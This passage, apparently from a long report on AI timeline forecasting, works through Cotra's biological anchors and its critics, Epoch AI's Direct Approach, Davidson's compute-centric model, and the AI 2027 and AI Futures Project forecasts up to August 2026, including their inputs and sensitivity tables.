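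Grok 4 provides a partial test of Cotra's lower compute anchors. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in training, five years after her base year. If algorithmic efficiency grew 1.7x a year, that is equivalent to 7 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, just under the lifetime median. At 3x a year it is equivalent to about 10^29, and at 6x about 4 × 10^30, close to the median for the short-horizon network. Grok 4 was not transformative, so the faster efficiency rates would rule out most of the lifetime anchor's range and some of the short-horizon anchor's. Training runs can rule out low requirements, but they can't show which of the higher ones is right.

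Cotra relied most on the three neural-network anchors, which together have 65% of the weight. They rest on the question of what it would cost to train a network as large as a brain using the methods of 2020. She estimated this with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples it needs to learn from, a relationship Cotra fitted to the results of existing networks. H, the effective horizon length, is how much subjective time it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets that feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years.

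Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that could pick up a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and three billion parameters, about the scale of a brain between a bee's and a mouse's. The total is 3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (Her report prints 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her total is the one for three billion.)

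For a transformative model, F is 10^16. To choose P, Cotra assumed the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks, where each parameter usually takes part in 1 to 100 operations per run. A model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second, so P lies between 10^13 and 10^17. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. With these values and a horizon of nine hours, the formula gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra combined probability distributions for the inputs instead of single values, and her median for the medium horizon was lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

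H was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, a range of eight or nine orders of magnitude, and the compute requirement varies by the same factor. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers contested this part of the analysis most.

The argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a training algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do. She expected that they would have to train a model to learn how to learn, which is called meta-learning. Evolution produced that ability in animals by selecting among them over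 generations that lasted months or years. If training has to select for the same ability, each comparison between two versions of a model might take just as long.

But developers can shorten the horizon. A person can reward a model straight away for behaviour that usually leads to good results, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. OpenAI's bot for the game Dota played matches of about 20 minutes but could learn with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its skill in close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

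Most kinds of useful training would mix quick skills with slow ones. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fraction *q* of the examples goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next-longest skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if *q* is 0.2. Nobody had measured anything like *q*, so Cotra spread her probability across short, medium and long horizons.

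Under the genome anchor, training could take much less compute. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far less than it would take to describe every synapse. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, and researchers might find a similarly compact way to specify a model. The model would then need only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, although it would still run at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and learn over horizons of one to 32 years.

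Cotra was sceptical that genome size sets the cost of training. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations a second, and nobody knew how to design a network like that. She also noted that mice have a genome about as large as ours, so if genome size did set the cost, a mouse-sized model that learned new video games quickly would have cost only two or three million dollars to train. Researchers had been trying to build such models without success.

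For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any one time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects other people's figures, most of them higher. One critic points out that evolution also needed an environment, and that simulating the Earth would take another 10^45 FLOP by one method, or 10^60 if done molecule by molecule. Another objection adds up to six orders of magnitude because life on Earth may have been lucky, and planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have no one to make such estimates. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in the other direction that evolution is a very inefficient search and that this anchor deserved a weight of only 3%. Karnofsky also considers it very conservative, since machine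 learning improves much faster than natural selection.

The dispute over the evolution estimate hardly affects Cotra's median date. Few of her scenarios make even 10^41 FLOP affordable before 2060, so whether the true figure is 10^41 or 10^60 mainly affects the probability she gives to transformative AI by 2100.

### Weights and the median year

Some of the inputs are well measured, such as synapse counts, firing rates and the length of the genome. K and α are fitted. The FLOP per synaptic signal, the tenfold allowance for inefficient designs, the horizon, the list of anchors and the weights are judgment calls. When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were in flux and that many inputs weren't "pinned down well".

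Cotra combined the compute requirement with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. The resulting model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model was likely to overestimate the chance in the next few years, when regulation or a lack of data could delay developers, and to underestimate it after many decades, because by then researchers might have found an entirely different route.

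A simplified version of the model shows how much the weights matter. It treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on Cotra's median for that anchor, with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of American GDP. A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and this amount doubles every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the compute required every three years from 2020. The resulting probability of transformative AI is 7% by 2030 and 49% by 2050, close to the results of the full model. Some time after 2060 the simplified model's probabilities become too high, because it leaves out Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic gains.

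| Weights | Median year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2050 |
| Evolution cut to 3%, the rest of its weight moved to the medium horizon | 2048 |
| All long-horizon weight moved to the short horizon | 2042 |
| All short-horizon weight moved to the long horizon | 2056 |
| "None of these" raised from 10% to 30%, the others reduced in proportion | 2058 |
| Medium horizon only, plus 10% for "none of these" | 2047 |
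| Short horizon only, plus 10% for "none of these" | 2036 |
| Long horizon only, plus 10% for "none of these" | 2062 |

Moderate changes to the weights move the median by two to eight years. Certainty about the horizon can move it much further, from 2036 to 2062, and that gap comes entirely from judgement. These figures also depend on fast growth. In the 2050s, in this version, each extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement adds a little over four years.

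Forecasters must also choose how to combine the anchors. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman's main reservation about the draft he reviewed in April 2020 was its "ecumenical" approach. A weighted mixture treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, of which at most one is right. A standard alternative, mentioned in the same discussion, treats several estimates as noisy measurements of one quantity and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the six anchors in the simplified model were independent measurements of that kind, they would combine into a single bell curve centred on 2 × 10^34 FLOP, with a standard deviation of only one order of magnitude.

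The median year would move only from 2050 to 2045, but the chance of transformative AI by 2030 would fall from 7% to almost zero, and the chance by 2050 would rise to 84%. Five of the anchors share one estimate of the brain's speed, so the anchors are not independent and the mixture is probably the safer choice. But Cotra's early and late probabilities depend heavily on how she combines the anchors, though her median does not.

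### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn thought the single values made the model overconfident. In a 2022 exercise, other people supplied these values.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the most relevant ones. Hadshar put their answers into the model but kept Cotra's compute requirement in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Institute.

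The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. They expected spending on the largest run to start at $35 million in 2024 and double every 8.4 years, while she had it starting at $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every 2.5 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for a task to halve every 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5.

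| | Cotra's inputs | Median superforecaster | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The aggressive and conservative columns together amount to a 90% confidence interval for the median forecast. They use the same anchors and weights, but their median dates are forty years apart, several times the shift caused by most changes to the weights. The growth of spending made the biggest difference.

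The questions put to the superforecasters didn't exactly match Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters predicted the retail price of a chip, but large companies pay only a third to a half of that, and their forecast for algorithms covered only image classification up to 2030. Their forecast for the largest run in 2024 was already too low when Hadshar wrote in 2023. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of large runs grew 2.4x a year, which means it doubled about every ten months.

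The superforecasters did not believe the model's output either. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which was the survey's definition of transformative AI. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. They would probably have rejected some of Cotra's assumptions, perhaps including the compute requirement, but nobody asked them to estimate that requirement themselves.

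### Whether the anchors constrain the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* set off a long debate.

Yudkowsky starts from an earlier forecast of the same kind. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain and predicted human-level machines between 2010 and 2020, when he expected computers to match it. Yudkowsky argues that even if Moravec was right about the biology, he had no grounds for assuming that people with enough computing power would know how to turn it into intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's more complex model makes the same assumption.

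Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's figures for computation per second, parameters and training examples describe one particular method, and would mean nothing if the first AGI used another. He also thought that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He noted that Cotra's median was exactly thirty years after her report, matching a joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

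If Yudkowsky is right, the anchors give no reason to expect a late date. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did because people would keep looking for better methods.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one gigantic run of trial and error, that compute probably isn't the only obstacle, and that the model leaves out factors that are sure to be important. He compares it unfavourably with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. But he thinks the model still limits the range of sensible dates, because if a crude and wasteful method becomes affordable by some year, somebody will probably have used that method or a cheaper one by then.

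Karnofsky reasons that by 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and would have had forty years to deal with the other obstacles. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He normally takes that phrase to mean 60–65%, but here he reduces it to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. He gives two in three for 2100 and at least 10% for 2036. He would find it hard to understand a probability below 25% or above 75% for 2060. These limits are also his own judgement, and the model alone can't produce them.

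Yudkowsky argued that the estimate is an upper bound only if the crude method works, and he suspected that it didn't. This is their main disagreement, and it has become easier to assess since 2021. Language models kept improving as they grew, well past the level at which he expected them to stall, though part of the gain came from reinforcement learning on top of prediction. That is fairly good evidence that the method Cotra described can achieve much of what transformative AI requires, and weaker evidence that it can achieve all of it.

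An upper bound also depends on compute growing until it reaches the high anchors, which is why the blogger nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around Moore's law. An upper bound on the date is the right kind of evidence for Carlsmith's premise that APS systems will be possible by 2070. The anchors give little support to the claim that transformative AI won't arrive before 2040, since a method that needs less compute could arrive at any time.

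Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the dispute in 2026 and concluded that the much-criticised anchors had barely distorted the forecast, because the low and high ones cancel out. A forecaster who keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gets almost the same date (in the simplified model, 2047 instead of 2050). Alexander thought Cotra's median was too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

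The choice of horizon matters more than Alexander allows. He suggests that it makes little difference when the gap to cross is twelve orders of magnitude, but the short and long horizons give dates 26 years apart in the simplified model. The mixture looks stable only because Cotra gave them similar weights, and Alexander himself wonders whether she was lucky.

He also argues that METR's results have ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are now working through those that take hours. But METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs for each lesson in training. If models that learned largely by predicting the next word can do work that takes hours, that could equally be evidence that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks, as some of the people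 Cotra consulted expected. The short-horizon anchor will be very hard to defend once developers have gone well past 10^31 FLOP of effective compute without producing a transformative model.

### Scaling laws instead of biology

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws for language models' prediction error, without reference to brains.

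Even a perfect predictor of human writing would make some errors, because people are not fully predictable. The error a model makes beyond that minimum reflects how much its text differs from human text. It also determines how quickly an ideal judge, reading the model's output, would realise that a machine wrote it. If each token gives the judge 0.01 units of evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds, then reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes 4.6 units, or about 460 tokens. In general,

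length needed to detect the model = evidence the judge requires / excess error per token

Barnett and Besiroglu start by choosing a length over which the model's work should be indistinguishable from a person's. They then calculate how small the excess error must be and use the scaling law to find the compute that would achieve it. A model that could write whole scientific papers no judge could tell from a scientist's could do a good part of a scientist's job. The method gives an upper bound on the compute required, because a model might be transformative without imitating people so well.

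According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the interactive Direct Approach model that Epoch AI released in May 2023 gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036 with its default inputs. Those defaults extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff. The median is fourteen years earlier than Cotra's, but Epoch AI also assumed much faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, so the difference doesn't show that scaling laws imply a lower compute requirement than biological comparisons do.

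The scaling law is fitted to many training runs, which makes it a much firmer basis than FLOP per synaptic signal. But the forecaster still has to judge how long a piece of work the model must be able to imitate before it counts as transformative. The forecaster must also make a smaller judgement about how much slower a human judge would be than an ideal one. The length of the work plays much the same role as Cotra's horizon, and the estimate is at least as sensitive to it as Cotra's is to the horizon.

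DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the excess error falls with roughly the 0.3 power of both the number of parameters and the amount of data. If developers increase the two together, the error falls with about the 0.15 power of compute. Making the passage ten times longer requires a tenfold smaller error, which takes between six and seven orders of magnitude more compute. The compute estimates of a forecaster who picks the length of a short paper and one who picks the length of a book could easily differ by that much. If effective compute grows 12x a year, that difference moves the forecast date by about six years.

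## Simulation models that turn trends into dates

In Cotra's model, spending on compute, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency follow curves that she chose in advance, and these would not change even if an AI system could do a tenth of the world's research. Later forecasters built simulations so that the curves would change once AI systems helped with research and investors saw how much money AI could make them. A simulation starts from the present, works out how much of the research AI systems can do, adds that to the human effort, calculates how much faster progress becomes, and repeats these steps until it reaches some milestone.

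### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published a draft of such a model in 2023, and Epoch AI built an interactive version. His earlier base-rate estimates had deliberately ignored the technology, but here he followed Cotra in assuming that AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows, and that enough of it will produce AGI. In the model, AGI means AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably hand the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson put the requirement at 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s, between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

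He then estimated how much effective compute a weaker system would need to readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much. He interpolated between the two, so every level of effective compute in the model corresponds to a share of tasks. Doing 20% of tasks takes 100 times as much effective compute as doing 1%.

The estimate of four orders of magnitude draws on seven considerations, some of which suggest a smaller gap. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but people have at most twice as long to learn. Developers who make a model three times bigger normally also train it on three times as much data, so a threefold increase in model size might raise intelligence by more than the step from chimpanzee to human did. The correlation between brain size and IQ also suggests a smaller gap.

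Other considerations suggest a wide gap, because AI has large advantages at some tasks and none at others. It does better when examples are plentiful, answers are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes do little harm. Extrapolated scores of GPT-style models suggested that they would master some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and Davidson expected tasks across the economy to vary more than language benchmarks do. He also noted that the arguments from chimpanzees and IQ treat intelligence as a single scale, which leaves out AI's uneven advantages, the main reason to expect a wide gap. Of these considerations, the benchmark comparison comes closest to a measurement, and it covers only a few language tests.

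The feedback works through labour and investment. In the simplest case, AI does a share *f* of research tasks at negligible cost and the researchers move to the remaining tasks. This multiplies the effective research workforce by 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.25 at 20%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Davidson used growth models from economics to turn extra research into faster progress, with each doubling of research input yielding 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency for software. Investment rises too, because AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The world was then spending roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research.

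Davidson thought that effective compute would probably grow more than 5x a year between the 20% system and AGI, and possibly 100x. Growing by four orders of magnitude takes 5.7 years at 5x a year and two years at 100x. He estimated that, even without sudden jumps in progress, the transition had about a 60% chance of taking less than five years and a 15% chance of taking less than one. He got these figures by running the simulation many times with varied inputs and then adjusting the results himself, and he warned that new arguments could easily change them.

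If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap also brings AGI sooner, because the 20% system needs less compute and arrives earlier, which gives it longer to speed up research. With Davidson's settings, narrowing the gap enough to cut the time to cross it by two years delays AGI by three years.

### New growth rates and one new guess

A re-run of the model in early 2025 changed two things. The first was the growth rate of effective compute, which was originally about 2.5x a year in the interactive model. Epoch AI's trends gave about 12x, combining 4–5x for training compute with 3x for algorithmic efficiency.

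The second was the assumed capability of current AI systems. In 2023 Davidson thought that AI added less than $100 billion a year to the economy and therefore couldn't readily do 1% of cognitive tasks. The re-run assumed that systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. The best of them had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and the assumed gap in effective compute between doing 1% and 100% of tasks is six orders of magnitude. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure.

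| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The growth rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years, and the 2.5% figure, which is a judgment, brings it forward by eight. The evidence for 2.5% was METR tests in which the best models matched researchers working for a few hours, interviews in which AI researchers disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work, and a price check. If AI did about 1% of a researcher's work, someone earning $500,000 a year might pay around $500 a month for it, which seemed low if anything. This evidence supports a figure between 1% and 10%, the range the re-run's author gave.

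The requirement varies widely within that range. If each tenfold increase in the share of tasks takes three orders of magnitude, systems that can do 1% of research today are six orders of magnitude short of full automation, and systems that can do 10% are three short. At 12x growth a year, the difference between the two is nearly three years.

The dates depend little on the simulation. Growth of 12x a year from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024 reaches 2 × 10^32 in 4.9 years, or late 2029, and Davidson's 10^36 in 8.3 years, or 2033. The full model gives late 2028 and late 2034, both within two years of this simple extrapolation.

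| Input | Davidson, 2023 | Re-run, 2025 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | about 2.5x | about 12x | Set by hand in 2023, fitted in 2025 |
| Effective compute of the best current models | not used to set the requirement | about 10^27 FLOP | Partly measured; the figures for closed models are inferred from prices |
| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of software research | 1.25 | 1.25 | Fitted, loosely |
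| Share of tasks that current AI can do | under 1% of all cognitive tasks | 2.5% of AI research tasks | Judged |
| Gap from 20% to 100% of tasks | 4 orders of magnitude | unchanged | Judged |
| Gap from 1% to 20% | 2 orders | unchanged | Judged |
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36 FLOP | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | Judged; in 2025 calculated from the rows above |
| Growth in chip spending once investors take notice | 19% a year | unchanged | Judged |
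| Delay between training a system and using it | none | none | Judged |

Some of these choices have little effect. Raising the growth in chip spending from 19% to 40% a year, for example, shortens the last stretch by only about four months. The re-run also includes two extreme cases. In the aggressive case, 10% of research is already automatable, the gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude, and AI does all tasks by the end of 2026. In the conservative case, 1% of research is automatable, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, growth slows, and AI does all tasks by the mid-2030s.

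Another objection to the 2.5% is that it refers to AI research, while the forecast is for the whole economy. AI research is unusually easy to automate because it is largely writing code and needs no robots. Davidson expected AI to reach any given share of research tasks well before it reached the same share of the economy, so using the research share to place current systems on the economy-wide scale makes them look closer to full automation than they are.

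Readers also questioned the costs. In the re-run's central scenario, developers train the best models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, a figure the author soon conceded was too low. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's training run cost $400 million in a year when OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute. The author replied that a run using 5% of a company's compute budget might still fit the scenario, but that the model could then no longer be used to show that full automation was affordable.

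The most serious objection is to the model's definition of effective compute. In the re-run, algorithmic efficiency rises by six or seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, while hardware efficiency rises by about four. This counts as progress because the model multiplies algorithms by compute. Under the alternative formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, a large part of that jump would have no effect. This matters most for what happens after full automation, while the date of full automation depends more on growth before the jump.

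### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about three years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of its creators, says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to the median forecast that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo held when they began writing. The group published a separate timelines model alongside the scenario.

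AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when AI companies will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding side of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run. One method extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It allows for a faster doubling time of about four months, as in 2024 and 2025, for the possibility that doublings speed up, and for AI systems helping with research along the way.

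The blogger titotal published a long critique in 2025, and much of it concerned the second allowance. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, then *n* doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, so it passes any threshold, however high, before then. The starting point also matters less than it would with a constant doubling time. On this formula, reaching 2,000 hours takes 21 months from a 16-hour horizon and 33 months from a one-minute horizon, a difference of 12 months. With a constant doubling time, the difference would be 40 months. A model like this uses METR's data for its starting point and initial speed, but its forecast depends mostly on the assumed 10%.

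Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that titotal had found mistakes in the model, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Each doubling of the time horizon could plausibly take less time than the one before. Someone who can do a task that takes two years may need little extra skill to do one that takes four, and an AI system as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition. But neither point shows that the rate of speedup should be 10%, and the data on past horizons were too sparse to settle it.

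Readers also disagreed about the third allowance, for AI's help with research. One guessed that removing it would move Lifland's median from about 2029 to about 2031. The AI Futures Project later reduced this allowance for the period before coding is fully automated. That was a significant part of why its *AI Futures Model* (2025) dated the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. The old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had allowed for unknown errors.

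### The horizon an automated coder needs

The AI Futures Model replaces the superhuman coder milestone with the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the first version of the model, the time horizon determines how much effective compute is needed to reach this milestone.

If the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 12x a year, each doubling corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase in effective compute, and a threshold ten doublings away needs about 4,000 times the present level. The simulation works out when effective compute will reach that level. The date is later if companies build data centres more slowly, and earlier if AI systems speed up research. Until August 2026, the modellers ignored the help AI was already giving to research when they converted horizon doublings into effective compute. They therefore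 underestimated the growth in effective compute behind the recent horizons, and so how much an automated coder would need.

The threshold is easiest to understand in hours, with 2,000 hours in a working year. The first two rows of this table start from 16 hours, the limit of METR's current tasks, and the next two start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
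|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 1 working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3 working years | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | 1 working year | 10.7 | 43 months | 75 months |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | 3 working years | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

The rows for 80% success apply to Kokotajlo, whose threshold is an 80% horizon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), he cut that threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Starting from a 50% horizon would make the automated coder look nearly four doublings closer than it is. The project didn't specify in the update whether a year means 2,000 working hours or 8,766 calendar hours. Working years are the natural reading because METR measures horizons in working time. Calendar years would add 2.1 doublings,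 or eight to fifteen months.

Cutting the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid 2028, so the threshold was probably not the main cause. He had also reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At a constant rate, 12.3 doublings would take 68 months at the old figure and 49 at the new one, a difference of about a year and a half. Lifland changed his estimate to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. The project attributed the faster rate to METR's new task suite, the results of newer models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and a new analysis of the older data. The forecasters fitted the doubling time to a stretch of the data that they chose.

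Neither change explains how Kokotajlo reached 2028. A constant four-month doubling time from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, gives a one-year 80% horizon in September 2029. To get there by mid 2028, the doublings must speed up, either by themselves or because AI helps with research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, as in the old model, the horizon would reach one year in May 2028, after 27 months instead of 43. The judgement that doublings will speed up at this rate therefore moves the date 16 months earlier.

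By August the project was looking for alternatives to the horizon method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon is long enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and their estimates lead to vastly different dates.

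### Uplift, revenue and research taste

The project's preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so the modellers track the amount above 1 and assume it grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The gain above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Other plausible values for the same inputs give the dates below.

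| One input changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x, the low end of a METR experiment | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.7x, a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for all AI research labour | August 2028 |
| Uplift now 4x, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of an automated coder 32x, as in the full model | September 2028 |

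The threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds four months, while tripling the required horizon adds six months at the fastest doubling time and more at slower ones. But the present speed-up is far less certain than the present time horizon. METR's experiment found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks are too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The modellers lengthened that to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's impressions. Such surveys record employees' own estimates of their productivity, which the project suspects are too high.

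The third method fits the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In the project's fit, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The modellers then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. The method does not account for changes in profit margins or in the share of chips that serve customers. It also assumes that the relation will last, which the modellers partly doubt. Anthropic's revenue has grown 10x a year, but the modellers' medians for current growth are between 5x and 7x because they expect a slowdown soon.

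With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave almost the same date, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement counts for something, since a forecaster who tunes one set of parameters can't easily see the effect on the others. But he guessed the key parameters for all three methods, and all three use the same simulation and compute projections. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters.

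Once coding is automated, research progress depends more on the quality of experiments, and so on what the modellers call research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas and learn from the results. The model has one parameter for how fast AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and another for how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead all set the second parameter at around four. For the rate of improvement, Lifland raised his figure from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, Halstead chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept 3. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in preliminary results on tasks whose answers can be checked.

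| Input to the AI Futures Model | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon | METR's estimates | Fitted to measured successes and failures |
| Present doubling time of the horizon | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 (Lifland) | Fitted, over a chosen period |
| How much doublings speed up | disputed | Judged |
| 80% horizon of an automated coder | 1 year (Kokotajlo) | Judged |
| Present coding uplift | 2x (Kokotajlo) | Judged, using surveys and an experiment |
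| Doubling time of uplift above 1 | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Judged, using surveys |
| Uplift of an automated coder | 20x in the simple version | Judged |
| Revenue per point on the capabilities index | tenfold per 15 points | Fitted |
| Revenue at which an automated coder appears | a guess by each author | Judged |
| Research taste parameters | 2.3 to 3, and about 4 | Judged, using an unpublished evaluation |
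| Weights on the three methods | set by each author | Judged |

Each forecaster adjusts the model's result. In August Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes he might have missed and possible shortages of training data. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier because progress seemed to be running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

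| Forecaster | Median before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10–90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

All three used the same model and the same public data, yet Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after April 2030 and Lifland gave nearly 50%. Since August, their forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows development, for example through a pause or a new law. They are therefore forecasts of when the technology will be possible, which is what Carlsmith's premise is about.

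### The November 2026 revision

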